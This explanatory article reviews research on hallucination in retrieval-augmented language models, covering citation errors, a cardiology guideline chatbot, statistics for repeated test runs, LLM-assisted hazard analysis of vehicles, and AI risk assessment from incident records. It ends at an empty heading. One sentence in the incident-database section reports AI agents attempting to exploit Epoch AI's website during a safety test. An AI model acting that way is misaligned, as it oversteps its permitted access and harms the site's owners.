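For the research questions, Fan and colleagues measured the two faults separately. With web search, the share of claims with a missing or wrong reference fell from 38.6% to 7.0% for Claude and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2. The share whose source did not support the claim fell from 83.9% to 29.5% for Claude, but only from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2. One likely reason is that the models could not open the PDF files in their search results, where many papers give their details, so a model could find a real paper's title and still have to guess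 what the paper found.

An automated judge made these decisions. On about 120 claims from ten answers, it agreed with two human readers 97% of the time about whether the reference was right and 88% of the time about whether the source supported the claim. Unsupported claims are harder to detect, even for software that can read the full text, so their rates are less certain. *LexAgentHallu* (2026), a newer benchmark for legal agents, also counts misapplied real sources separately from invented ones.

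Fan and colleagues tested models in conversations with two follow-up questions each. In law, medicine and research, the hallucination rate rose as the conversation went on. Between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in a model's first answer appeared again later. By then the model's earlier answer was part of its prompt, so a false citation could influence the next answer in the same way as a retrieved passage.

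## One cardiology question asked 100 times in a retrieval system

A conversation can change what a retrieval system searches for as well as what the model writes. *RAG in clinical practice* (Jung, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested this by asking the same system one question about heart drugs hundreds of times. The system's only source was the European Society of Cardiology's 2024 guideline on chronic coronary syndromes, the long-term forms of coronary heart disease.

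Software split the guideline into overlapping passages of 1,000 characters and used a vector search to pick five for each question. OpenAI's gpt-5-mini then wrote the answer. In the question, an imaginary patient who had had coronary bypass surgery after a heart attack asked which antiplatelet drug (one that makes blood clots less likely) such patients should take for life, how strongly the guideline recommends it, and when they might take two antiplatelet drugs for a limited time.

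The researchers asked the question 100 times with no earlier conversation, and 100 times after each of five longer histories. A second OpenAI model, o3, wrote the 50 earlier questions, all on related topics, and the system answered them. A third, GPT-5, compared each answer with the retrieved passages and labelled it factual or a hallucination.

| Earlier exchanges | Hallucinations per 100 answers |
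|---|---|
| None | 5 |
| 10 | 40 |
| 20 to 50 | 37 to 44 |

### How a conversation can shift the search

Jung and colleagues blame the search. In their system, the conversation influences which passages the retriever picks, although they don't explain exactly how. If the software adds the whole conversation to the search text, ten exchanges of 150 words each would add 1,500 words to a question of about 65. The question would then make up only about 4% of the text, and the text's vector would mostly reflect the earlier topics.

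With no conversation history, the retriever found the sentence that recommends 75 to 100 milligrams of aspirin a day for life after bypass surgery. The guideline rates this recommendation Class I, its highest grade, and the evidence level A, also the highest. After ten exchanges, the retriever returned a passage about a different procedure and group of patients, those who had received a stent and also needed an anticoagulant.

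The model still gave the right advice on aspirin, but it added that a short course of two drugs after bypass surgery is "Class IIb, Level B", meaning doctors may consider it, and that taking two drugs after a heart attack is Class I. GPT-5 found neither grade in the passages and labelled the answer a hallucination.

The example doesn't fit the explanation perfectly. In its notes on this answer, GPT-5 also listed lifelong aspirin after bypass surgery and the evidence that two drugs help keep the grafts open, apparently as points the passages supported. If so, some of the five passages were still about bypass surgery, and the search had only partly drifted.

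### Correct grades counted as hallucinations

Both grades appear to be correct. *Patient-centred anti-platelet therapy following coronary artery bypass graft surgery* (De Laurentis, Sahdev and Jahangiri, 2026) reviews the European guidelines, including the one in Jung and colleagues' system. That guideline rates two anti-platelet drugs after bypass surgery as Class IIb, Level B, for patients with a higher risk of a blocked graft and a low risk of bleeding. A separate European guideline from 2023 gives a Class I recommendation to resume two drugs for at least 12 months in patients who have the operation after a heart attack or a similar emergency.

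The grades in the example match the guidelines but were missing from the retrieved passages. The statement is therefore better described as unsupported, although Jung and colleagues describe the example as containing an incorrect recommendation class. The question was about a patient who had had a heart attack, so part of the answer belongs to a guideline that the system did not have.

This way of judging also makes the standard depend on what the retriever finds. Suppose the model writes the same correct sentence about aspirin in two runs. The sentence counts as factual in a run where the retriever found the aspirin passage, but as a hallucination in one where it found only passages about stents. Part of the rise from 5 to 40 could therefore have happened without any change in the answers.

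The model may also have copied a grade from an earlier turn in the conversation, when the retriever might have found the right passage. *MTRAG* (Katsis, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2025), an IBM benchmark of conversations, counts an answer as faithful if either the passages or the earlier turns support it. Jung and colleagues' judge did not count earlier turns as support.

An unsupported grade is still a fault in a system that is supposed to answer from its source, because a doctor can't trace it. But the 40% doesn't measure how often the medical advice was wrong, which would require comparing the answers with the complete guidelines. Jung and colleagues also don't report having doctors check GPT-5's labels.

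### Search drift or a distracted model

The conversation went into both the search and the model's prompt, and no experiment separated their effects. The researchers could have searched on the question alone while still showing the model the conversation, and then done the reverse. If the first test had brought the rate back to about 5%, the cause would be the search.

The split within each set of 100 runs suggests that the search is not the whole story. The question and the history were the same every time, so a plain vector search should have returned the same five passages every time. After ten exchanges, 40 answers failed and 60 passed. If the passages were the same, the difference came from how the model wrote the answer or from how GPT-5 judged it. Search drift could then explain why the rate rose, but not why one run failed and the next one passed. (If a model rewrote the question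 before each search, the passages could have varied too.)

*Same Agent, Different Answers* (2026) describes a cleaner design. The researchers ran every search twice and confirmed that both runs returned the same documents in the same order. They then kept those documents fixed and sent each prompt to the model twice, so retrieval can't have caused any difference between the two answers.

There is good evidence that conversation harms the writing step too. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, took 750 questions that each require several facts and had a simulated user reveal them one clue at a time. They ran 1.5 million conversations with ten models and seven retrieval methods, and scored answers from 0 to 100 by their word overlap with the reference answer. Without retrieval, the average score fell from 23 to 19 when the question arrived in pieces. When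 the retriever found every necessary passage for both the whole question and the question in pieces, answers to the question in pieces still scored 11.6 points lower.

The conversations also made the answers less repeatable. Handa and Azad ran each question five times and measured the gap between its better and worse runs (the 90th and 10th percentiles). That gap grew 47%, from 13.4 points to 19.7, while the score of the better runs fell by only 1.9 points. This supports Jung and colleagues' broader claim that a long conversation makes a retrieval system less reliable, but it isn't a replication of their work, because their cardiology question was complete in itself and followed a conversation about other things.

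### A temperature setting that the model rejects

Jung and colleagues report that they set the temperature to 0 "to produce deterministic outputs". According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2*, a request to gpt-5-mini that includes a temperature raises an error. A developer in the forum thread *GPT-5 models* quotes the error message for the GPT-5 family: "Only the default (1) value is supported."

The researchers may have entered a temperature of 0 in good faith. Some software that passes requests to OpenAI removes the setting automatically. Braintrust, which sells tools for testing AI products, does this with stored prompts for models that don't accept a temperature. No evidence shows which software the study used, but gpt-5-mini most likely ran at its default temperature of 1.

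If so, the variation between runs is mostly ordinary sampling. With true greedy decoding, the only source of variation would have been the small numerical differences that arise on a busy server, and most of the 100 answers would probably have contained the same claims. The 40% might then have been close to 0% or 100%, depending on whether the most probable answer included the unsupported grades. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how a system behaves at temperature zero. Repeating it exactly may soon be impossible, since OpenAI's *GPT-5 mini* lists the model as deprecated.

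### How many runs a test needs

A count of 5 in 100 leaves a lot of room for chance. A standard 95% confidence interval for a share p observed in n runs (the Wilson interval) is

[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96. For p = 0.05 and n = 100 this gives (0.069 ± 0.047) / 1.038, or about 2% to 11%. For 40 in 100 it gives 31% to 50%. The two ranges are far apart, so chance can't explain the increase. The differences between 37 and 44 at the longer histories are well within chance, and the data show no sign that 50 exchanges are worse than 10.

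Most evaluations ask each question once. Such a test would have missed the fault 95% of the time with no conversation history and 60% of the time after ten exchanges. A tester who asked the question once in each condition would have missed the fault both times in 57% of cases (0.95 × 0.60).

The chance of seeing at least one failure in n independent runs is 1 − (1 − p)^n:

| True failure rate | Seen in one run | Seen in ten runs | Runs needed for a 95% chance |
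|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 18% | 149 |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 59 |
| 11% | 11% | 69% | 26 |
| 40% | 40% | 99% | 6 |

Measuring a rate takes more runs than detecting a fault. A tester would need about 370 runs to estimate a rate near 40% to within 5 percentage points.

More runs of the same question can't show how the system does on other questions, however. If a test asks m questions k times each, the variance of the average failure rate is

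B/m + W/(mk)

where B is how much the true rate varies between questions and W is the average variance between runs of one question. Jung and colleagues had m = 1. Going from 100 runs to 10,000 would have shrunk the second term and left B untouched. Their confidence intervals therefore apply to this question, after this particular conversation, and to nothing wider. For a fixed budget, a developer who wants an average should ask many questions a few times, and then spend extra runs on the ones where a rare failure would be dangerous.

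The cardiology study repeated a single question. *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation* (Gupta, Bhatia and Li, 2026) covers 739 questions about product documentation, each put to a working Adobe system ten times. The system is an agent that decides what to search for and how often. It found the right page in 61.5% of all runs, in at least one run for 69.4% of questions, and in every run for 50.9% of questions.

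If the agent had the same 61.5% chance of finding the page on every run of every question, it would have succeeded in all ten runs on fewer than 1% of questions. It actually succeeded in all ten on about half of them and in none on about 31%. Results varied on the other 18.5%, where the agent succeeded in about 57% of runs, so the result of a single test on one of those questions is close to random.

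Pairing up the ten answers to each question gives 33,255 pairs, and a judge model marked 8,092 of them (24%) as different in substance. Gupta and colleagues traced each difference to the first step where the two runs diverged. Searching accounted for 43.9% of the differences, often because the runs began with different numbers of searches. For a question about administrative reports, one run used four searches and another used three. These shares depend on the similarity thresholds the researchers chose.

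In 185 pairs, or about one in 180, the answers contradicted each other outright although both runs had followed the same search steps. A user who asked only once could not notice the contradiction. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that ten runs are too few to measure rare faults.

### Searching on the latest question alone

Jung and colleagues recommend storing the conversation separately from the evidence, so that the retriever sees only the latest question, but they did not test this. For their question, the search would then be the same as with no history, so it should return the original passages. It is uncertain whether the hallucination rate would also return to 5%, because the model would still have the conversation in its prompt.

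The IBM benchmark supports the idea. Katsis and colleagues used 110 conversations that people wrote while talking to a live system. Searching on the full conversation, or even on a few turns, did consistently worse than searching on the last message alone, and the retriever often kept returning the same passages.

Many messages make no sense without the earlier conversation. If a user asks who runs Apple and then types "its address?", a search using only the second message doesn't include the company's name. Katsis and colleagues had a model rewrite such messages as complete questions, such as "What is the address of Apple Inc?" Searching with the rewritten question worked better than searching with the last message alone for all three retrievers they tried. For one retriever, the share of relevant passages found in the top five results rose from 30% to 37%.

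Even with rewriting, the best retriever found 89% of the relevant passages for opening questions and 47% for later ones. Unclear wording explains little of this gap, since the retriever found only 48% for later questions that could be understood on their own. The opening questions may have been easier because the writers took them from existing question sets or based them on particular documents.

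Handa and Azad found the opposite. Searching on all the user's messages gave better answers than searching on only the latest one for six of their seven retrieval methods, the exception being keyword search. Their simulated users never repeated earlier clues, so a search on the latest message left out most of the question. Jung and colleagues' fix therefore suits questions like the one they tested, which contains everything the retriever needs, but it would make retrieval worse when a patient follows up with "and for how long?"

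Entries in a 2026 competition on retrieval in conversations combined the two approaches. *Sifei at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026) searched with both the last message and a rewritten version of it, which consistently worked better than using either one alone. *uva-irlab-conv at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026) prompts a model to rewrite only the last message, and then to mark down any passage that is relevant only to earlier turns. In the cardiology example, the second instruction could have lowered the stent passage's rank.

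### Checking grades against a database

Jung and colleagues' other main proposal, which they also did not build or test, is to check doses and recommendation classes against a structured database. Each row might hold a procedure, a group of patients, a treatment, a class and a level of evidence. After the model writes its answer, software would look up the matching row and compare the grades.

Such a check would have accepted "Class IIb, Level B" in the paper's example, because the guideline gives that grade. It tests whether a statement matches the guideline, whereas GPT-5 tested whether the retrieved passages supported it. A hospital using this check might find far fewer errors than 40 in 100, and could distinguish wrong grades from harmless gaps in the retrieved evidence.

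The check also has to find the right row in the database. If a language model writes the query, the result can vary from run to run. *Beyond Similarity Search* (2026) reports a test of three kinds of retrieval system on 20 questions, with three attempts at each question at temperature 0. The verdict on the answer changed between attempts for 7 of the 20 questions when a model wrote queries in SQL, for 2 when it searched a network of linked facts, and for none with an ordinary vector search. On some questions, one attempt could produce an honest refusal and another a false statement. Twenty questions are too few to rank the three methods, but a fixed lookup by procedure and drug code, like the one in the Shanghai hospital, would avoid this source of variation.

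## Hazard analyses of vehicles and other machines

Engineers who analyse the hazards of a new brake cannot look up the answers in an existing text, as clinicians can with a treatment guideline, because they are writing that text themselves. A retriever can supply safety standards, design documents and analyses of similar products, but some hazards of the new design may not appear in any of them. A language model that helps with this work has to identify all the hazards, including those its sources do not mention, without inventing any.

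### Rating hazards and looking for unsafe actions

Carmakers use hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), which the standard ISO 26262 requires early in a car's development. Engineers describe what a malfunction would do in a particular driving situation and give it three ratings. Severity (S0 to S3) is how badly it could hurt people, exposure (E0 to E4) is how often cars are in that situation, and controllability (C0 to C3) is how hard it would be for the driver or others to avoid harm. A table in the standard converts these into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D, where D brings the strictest requirements. Below A comes QM, which means that ordinary quality management is enough. If none of the ratings is zero, the table amounts to a sum:

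S + E + C = 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM.

If a car's brakes stop responding in town traffic, people could die (S3), and few drivers could avoid a crash (C3). Most trips include town traffic (E4). The three scores add up to 10, so the rating is ASIL D. In a dissertation on electromechanical brakes, Schrade likewise concludes that they must guarantee low decelerations at ASIL D.

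System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is based on the idea that accidents can result from unsafe interactions between components "none of which may have failed", as Leveson writes in *STPA Handbook*. Engineers first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then diagram which controllers command which parts, and ask how each command could be unsafe. Finally, they work out what could cause each unsafe command.

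A command can be unsafe in four ways. GPT-4o wrote the examples below for an aircraft's automatic brake, in a test that Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) describe in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*.

| The controller... | Example |
|---|---|
| does not give the command | No braking during an emergency landing |
| gives the command | Braking during the take-off run |
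| gives it too early, too late or out of order | Braking too late after an abandoned take-off |
| stops too soon or continues too long | Releasing the brakes too early during landing |

Raeisdanaei and colleagues point out that even a small system with 20 commands can have 80 unsafe control actions and 320 scenarios that explain them. Listing these is tedious, which makes using a language model attractive.

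### What each kind of error costs

A model might add a fluid leak to the analysis of a brake that contains no fluid. Engineers would lose time on it, and might lose more if they believed it. Balu, Geissler and colleagues explain in *Towards Automated Safety Requirements Derivation Using Agent-based RAG* (2025) that similar hazards share one safety goal, which takes the highest ASIL among them. One invented hazard rated D can therefore impose the strictest requirements on a part that needed only B. A reviewer can at least see the invented hazard in the analysis and remove it.

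A missed hazard is usually worse. If the analysis covers a brake that fails to engage but not one that releases too early on a hill, the early release may get no safety goal, requirement or test. The analysis can still look complete, so a reviewer has to think of the hazard independently.

An invented standard gives false authority to whatever cites it. Suppose a requirement that braking begin within 200 milliseconds cites a standard that does not exist. If an auditor notices, the team has to redo the work that depended on it. Otherwise, the car may have a limit that no expert judged safe.

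### An agent for each safety document

Balu and colleagues tested whether retrieval helps a model write safety requirements. They took 58 questions with expert answers from a published safety study of Apollo, an open self-driving platform. Each question named a component, a known weakness and sometimes a trigger. One example was a camera system that detects obstacles less well in moderate rain. The model had to state in one sentence what must not happen as a result of the weakness.

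The document collection contained the rest of the Apollo study and several automotive standards and regulations, including ISO 26262. Ordinary RAG searched all the passages together. In the agent-based version, a top-level agent first picked three documents. Each document had its own agent, which chose between searching for specific facts and using a summary, and then wrote a short answer to the question. The model that wrote the final requirement received these answers instead of the original passages.

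GPT-3.5, which was already an old model in April 2025, both wrote and judged the answers. Over ten runs, the answers were about equally similar to the experts' whether the model used agents, ordinary RAG or no documents. The experiment therefore doesn't show that either kind of retrieval improved the requirements. Balu and colleagues suggest that the task was too easy because general knowledge was enough for a good answer.

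The agents did much better than ordinary search on the relevance of the retrieved text. Ordinary search often took all its passages from one document, and some passages matched a word such as "insufficiencies" but had little to do with the question. But the comparison is uneven, because the judge saw raw passages from ordinary search, while the agents supplied text already written to answer the question. In the published example about rain, the final answer is that the system should also use sensors such as radar or lidar, and one of the agents' "retrieved" texts is word for word the same. An answer always agrees with a copy of itself, so the high consistency score does not show that the original documents support the answer.

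Here the detail fits Apollo, which has both kinds of sensor. But if an agent had invented a sensor, the final model would have received the false detail as evidence. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent-based retrieval, warns that such errors can spread and grow stronger from one step to the next.

The automated judge also gave puzzling verdicts on the ordinary system's answer about rain. It marked the answer as consistent with the passages but found none of its three main points in them. Balu and colleagues expect that human experts would prefer the agents' more detailed answers, but no expert reviewed them. The extra detail may not have been what the prompt asked for, since a recommendation to use radar describes what the system should do rather than what must not happen.

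### Risk ratings from industrial records

*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) reports a larger test, using 3,000 HARA cases collected from industrial projects. In every case a car produces drive force when it should not, but details such as the road, the weather, the speeds and who is nearby vary. Certified engineers wrote and rated the cases. Two reviewers agreed on about 90% of the annotations, and a senior engineer settled the rest.

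Nine models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, did two tasks on the 1,000 test cases. They first described the hazardous event, the resulting hazard and the people at risk. They then rated severity, exposure and controllability (which together determine the ASIL), wrote a safety goal, and estimated how long the fault could last before it became dangerous.

On the first task, another model scored the descriptions against the engineers' versions, and Wu and colleagues converted the scores to a scale from 0 to 1. Nearly all the models identified the people at risk almost perfectly in at least one of the two prompting conditions. But the best score for the chain of events that leads to harm was 0.200. Wu and colleagues say the models are generally good at describing hazardous events, which is hard to reconcile with that score.

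They attribute many of the errors to omitted context, such as a curve or a slippery road. In one example, the engineers wrote that the car was going downhill and the model wrote that the road was straight. The scenario printed in the paper mentions neither, so the model may not have been given any information about the slope. Some low scores may therefore reflect details in the reference that were missing from the input.

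The second task has clearer answers. The table shows the ASIL results for four models, all given solved examples in the prompt. In one condition the models also had to write out their reasoning first. Macro-F1 runs from 0 to 1 and gives every rating equal weight, so a model can't score well by getting only the most common rating right.

| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with reasoning | Macro-F1 | Macro-F1 with reasoning |
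|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 41.5% | 21.4% | 0.261 | 0.122 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 31.2% | 37.7% | 0.217 | 0.178 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38.7% | 44.6% | 0.259 | 0.202 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 23.7% | 53.3% | 0.178 | 0.247 |

GPT-5.5 had the highest macro-F1 of any model, at 0.261. A few fixed rules, such as rating severity S3 whenever a pedestrian or cyclist is involved, scored 0.171 and beat 5 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt.

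Written reasoning made one dangerous error much more common. Of the cases that the engineers rated A, B or C, the share that the nine models called QM rose from 14.9% to 41.0%. This may explain how two of the models in the table gained accuracy while their macro-F1 fell. If QM is the most common rating, a model that chooses it more often will be right more often but will also dismiss more of the real risks.

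The model was particularly weak at rating controllability. In one case, a car was slowing from 40 km/h with a vulnerable road user crossing 33 metres ahead. At a constant 40 km/h the car would take about three seconds to cover that distance, and the engineers judged the situation easy to control. Their ratings of S3, E4 and C1 add up to 8, which gives ASIL B. The model gave the same severity and exposure ratings but chose C3, which raised the result to ASIL D. Rating a situation as easier to control than it is would instead remove safety requirements.

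*SAFARI* does not show whether retrieval helps, because every prompt, with or without written reasoning, contained three solved cases that software had retrieved from the training data. Even with these three expert examples about the same malfunction, the models' ratings were not reliable.

### Finding every component

The results of the aircraft-brake test by Raeisdanaei and colleagues look much more favourable. They gave GPT-4o the control diagram, the losses and the hazards, and asked it for 50 unsafe control actions. Annotators who knew STPA marked 39 as correct and useful, 6 as correct but useless and 5 as incorrect. Of 50 scenarios that might cause harm, they marked 49 as correct and useful.

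But 22 of those 50 scenarios involved hazards from other systems. The prompt included hazards from the handbook's examples, such as those about satellites and a nuclear plant, and the model used some of them. In one scenario for the aircraft brake, a communication error prevents a satellite from collecting scientific data. The annotators marked all 22 as correct and useful, so we can learn little about the brake from the 98%. The test also didn't measure how many unsafe actions the model missed.

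Chen and Fleming (2026), in *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document*, measured omissions directly. They argue that ordinary retrieval, which they did not test, suits hazard analysis poorly because it returns the most relevant passages, whereas the analysis needs every sensor, controller and actuator (a part that acts on the machine, such as a brake motor). They built a system that reads the whole document several times and tested it on 100 patents with four models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

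Asking once found 65.6% of the components. Asking in different ways and combining the lists raised this to 87.8% with two questions, 90.7% with three and 92.1% with four. Chen and Fleming prove that omissions shrink exponentially if the attempts are independent. Independent attempts would have found 88.2% with two questions and 98.6% with four. The second question did about as well as the theory predicts, but the later ones added much less than predicted, which suggests that the models kept missing the same components.

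Combining the lists also added many wrong or repeated entries, and after four questions only 17% of entries were correct. The models then checked each entry against the document and took a majority vote, which raised the correct share to 74% but lowered the share of components found to 81%. The system's best completeness (92%) and best correctness (74%) therefore come from different stages.

In the last step, software combined the components into every possible unsafe case. This produced an average of 111 cases per document, compared with 4 when a model wrote the list itself. The larger number does not measure how many cases are valid. Each case needs a sensor, a controller and an actuator. If the models found 81% of each kind independently, the cases would cover 0.81³, or about 53%, of the real combinations. If 74% of the entries of each kind were correct, about 41% of the generated cases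 would contain only correct entries. Many of the others would be duplicates, because the models often listed one component under two names.

### A slot for every unsafe action

Fleming also worked on a tool in which software controls the list from the start. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (July 2026), Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues have a model write the losses, hazards and control structure. Code then creates one slot for every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe action. For each slot, the model must either describe an unsafe action or explain why the slot does not apply. Each unsafe action gets another slot for a safety constraint that would prevent it.

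For an emergency brake, the code might create a slot for "brake controller, apply brakes, too late". The model could add that the car hits a pedestrian, then write the constraint that the controller must brake within 200 milliseconds of detecting one. This method controls which questions the model has to answer, unlike constrained decoding, which blocks individual tokens.

Eight automatic checks then look for problems in the text, including vague words such as "timely", overconfident phrases, missing links between entries, and standards that are not on a reference list. If any check finds an error, an engineer can still read the draft, but the tool won't create a PDF or email the report unless an engineer records a reason for overriding the check.

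The grid of slots is complete only for the commands that the model listed. When models analysed the tool's own design, GPT-4o's analysis had 48 slots and Claude Sonnet 4's had 248, which implies 12 and 62 commands at four slots per command. Both analyses had every slot, but a controller that the model never listed would not show up as an empty slot.

For an automatic emergency brake for cars, Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 152 slots and Llama 3.3 70B averaged 53. The lists of losses from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek mentioned unnecessary braking, but Llama's did not. Llama's general entry about collisions would cover a crash caused by unnecessary braking, so its list is less detailed but does not necessarily miss a hazard.

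A slot marked "not applicable" can mean that the model judged there to be no danger or that its reply failed. When DeepSeek-V3 analysed three machines, eight of its replies were cut off or otherwise unusable, and the tool recorded them as not applicable. The log records these failures, but a reader who sees only the entries could mistake them for the model's judgements.

A filled slot can be false and still pass all the checks. The 200-millisecond constraint is specific, names a responsible controller and could cite ISO 26262, which is on the list of real standards. Software that checks for these features cannot determine whether 200 milliseconds is fast enough or whether the standard supports it. The check for vague wording may encourage the model to invent numbers, since it rejects "timely" but accepts a made-up figure. In its analysis of the tool, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote 156 constraints,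 all with a measurable condition, from a description of 227 words, so most of those conditions must have come from the model rather than the description.

The tool can add ready-made lists of typical hazards for cars, aircraft, medical devices and industrial systems, but it does not search a document collection. Tetteh and colleagues did not measure whether the lists reduce invented content. They also did not have safety engineers independently score the analyses, a step they call the most important validation still to be done.

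### Agreement between models and a result that disappeared

The tool can run the same analysis with several models and show where they disagree. Tetteh and colleagues measured this disagreement for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini by counting shared words and then by comparing vectors.

| Entries that matched | By shared words | By vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Losses | 26% | 87% |
| Hazards | 20% | 71% |
| Controllers | 75% | 79% |
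| Unsafe control actions | 22% | 75% |
| Safety constraints | 16% | 58% |

The first method divides the number of shared words by the number of distinct words in both entries, and accepts a match above 0.4. "Controller brakes late" and "braking command delayed" share no words, so they count as a disagreement. "Controller brakes late" and "controller brakes early" share two of four words, so they can count as a match although the errors are opposite. Comparing vectors identifies paraphrases better but can also miss such differences, and Tetteh and colleagues treat the second column as an upper limit. Even real agreement does not prove that an entry is true, because models can share an error. In one case, five models invented the same 104 package names.

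Tetteh and colleagues also withdrew an early finding, which suggested that stronger instructions made the tool's analysis more complete. The tool's prompt contains 29 principles, which they call a constitution. Of these, 21 concern the analysis, such as not inventing standards, and 8 concern the tool itself, such as logging every request to a model. In the early experiment, the tool analyzed its own design and mentioned all 8 principles about itself only when the prompt contained the full constitution.

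The effect disappeared when Tetteh and colleagues repeated the experiment at temperature zero with a fixed seed. With no principles in the prompt, the analyses mentioned 6 of the 8, and with the full constitution they mentioned 3. Over three repeats, the averages were 4.7 and 3.0. The team attributes most of the differences between versions of the prompt to noise.

The researchers call the repeats deterministic, but the results varied between seeds, even though the seed should make no difference at temperature zero. With no principles in the prompt, the number of slots had a mean of 143 and a standard deviation of 26. The requests went through OpenRouter, which may send them to different servers and does not guarantee that a seed will work. A single run at temperature zero could have misled the researchers just as the first experiment did.

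On 20 prompts designed to provoke faults such as invented citations, adding the 21 principles about analysis raised the average safety score from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2. Adding general principles about being helpful, harmless and honest made almost no difference. Tetteh and colleagues wrote both the principles and the scoring rules, so the gain partly measures how well the model followed their idea of a safe answer.

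### How much evidence there is

*From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues, Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering, August 2026) reviews 90 papers on language models in safety engineering and sorts them by their main method.

| Main method | All papers | HARA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting alone | 38 | 7 | 7 |
| Discussion without a full system | 26 | 5 | 1 |
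| Retrieval | 15 | 4 | 0 |
| Knowledge graph (a network of linked facts) | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Further training of the model | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Only a sixth of the papers relied mainly on retrieval, and none of those was about STPA. The review's text cites Raeisdanaei and colleagues as an example of retrieval for STPA, but their system puts the whole diagram into the prompt without searching for anything.

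Many of the papers used small or public examples. With a public example, a model may have seen the published analysis in training and be repeating it. Raeisdanaei and colleagues acknowledge this possibility for their handbook case. Gangopadhyay and colleagues did not attempt a full systematic review, so their counts describe the field only roughly. They also did not combine the papers' results to estimate how much retrieval reduces hallucination.

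One proposed framework for medical devices would record each generated statement's source and version, its assumptions, any warnings about weak support, and the reviewer's decision. If a new version of an infusion pump's software changed the timing of an alarm, the system would find the hazards and tests linked to that alarm and ask an expert to approve any updates. A reviewer could also use these links to check where a claim came from, which a filled template slot alone does not allow.

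The framework is still a proposal. Gangopadhyay and colleagues plan to compare it with prompting alone and with ordinary retrieval, using unpublished cases and analyses by experts. They want to measure unsupported claims and the share of expert-identified hazards that each method finds. Balu and colleagues made a similar three-way comparison in 2025, but they used a public case, and GPT-3.5 was the only judge.

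## AI risk assessments built on incident records

Like engineers analysing a new brake, an organisation that plans to use an AI system has to list harms that have not happened yet. A retriever can find a report that Microsoft's chatbot Tay posted racist messages in 2016, but no document records what a chatbot still in development will do. A claim such as "unfair discrimination is a risk in a car's voice-command system" combines facts about past harms with a judgement that something similar could happen in the car. Retrieval can supply the facts, and three recent systems test how far it can also support the judgement.

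### The AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did. Sean McGregor started it with sponsorship from the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) traces the idea to incident reporting in aviation. By mid-November 2026, the numbering had reached Incident 1828, in which AI agents tried to exploit the website of the research group Epoch AI during a safety test.

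Anyone can submit a report to the database, usually a news article, and editors decide which incident it belongs to. Russo, Orlando and colleagues (2025), in *Automating AI Failure Tracking*, give the example of a robot that punctured a can of bear repellent in an Amazon warehouse. One report's headline gives the number of workers who needed treatment (54), and another's gives the number who went to hospital (24). *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020), the database's founding paper, explains that it collects several reports of each incident because people often disagree about what happened. Having several reports also means that the record contains more of the words a user might search for. In October 2024 the database held 815 incidents and 3,805 reports. It lists alleged harms that have not yet occurred separately, as issues.

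*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) describes two sets of labels for the incidents, one for harms and one for a system's goals, methods and failures. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied the harm labels to nearly 300 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024 and then stopped. Two people classified each incident independently, and colleagues reviewed their work. Language models now do much of the labelling. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes a tool that sorts the whole database by MIT's taxonomy of AI risks, and MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a model to rate the severity of each incident in 13 categories of harm.

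The number of entries about a risk in the database is a poor guide to how common that risk is. Atherton (2026), one of the database's editors, reports that the 148 incidents added between May and July 2026 included a large group from Kosovo and others found by searching older reporting. The database also leaves out AI systems that worked without trouble, so it can't show how often a kind of system fails.

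### Turning a risk into searchable claims

In *LITMUS*, Tirupathi, Daly and colleagues (2026) at IBM adapted fact-checking software to assess risks. They accept that two equally well-informed experts can disagree about whether a risk applies, so their system looks for evidence and leaves the judgement to a person.

The user supplies a description of a planned use, and the software pairs it with one of 24 risks from the MIT taxonomy to form the claim "R is a risk in U". A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, splits this into smaller claims. For voice commands in a car, it produced two: that discrimination is a risk in the voice-command function, and that it is a risk in using language understanding for that function. The software runs a web search for each and works out whether the results support or contradict it. A probabilistic model then combines the results into a probability for each smaller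 claim, which counts as supported if the probability is clearly above one half. The final score is

score = supported claims / all claims

and the verdict is "supporting" only if the score is above 0.5. If the system supports one of two smaller claims, the score is exactly 0.5 and the verdict is "contradicting".

In the car example, the search returned 14 results and the system judged both claims to be supported, with an average probability of 0.999999. This probability reflects how strongly the retrieved text backs the claims, not the chance that the car will discriminate against anyone, and it rises quickly when results agree. As a rough illustration, six independent results that each favoured a claim by nine to one would turn even odds into 9^6, or about 530,000 to one. But web pages about AI bias often repeat one another, so they are not independent. Several of the 14 results were about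 self-driving cars, which have little to do with voice commands, although one was a study of bias in speech recognition.

By default, LITMUS searches the open web through Google and doesn't rate the credibility of what it finds. The results for the car included a *Forbes* article and a personal website. A user can substitute a curated collection, which Tirupathi and colleagues suggest for high-stakes uses but did not test. They ran the language model at temperature zero, but the verdict can still change because a live search can return different pages on another day.

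### The test on real incidents and made-up cases

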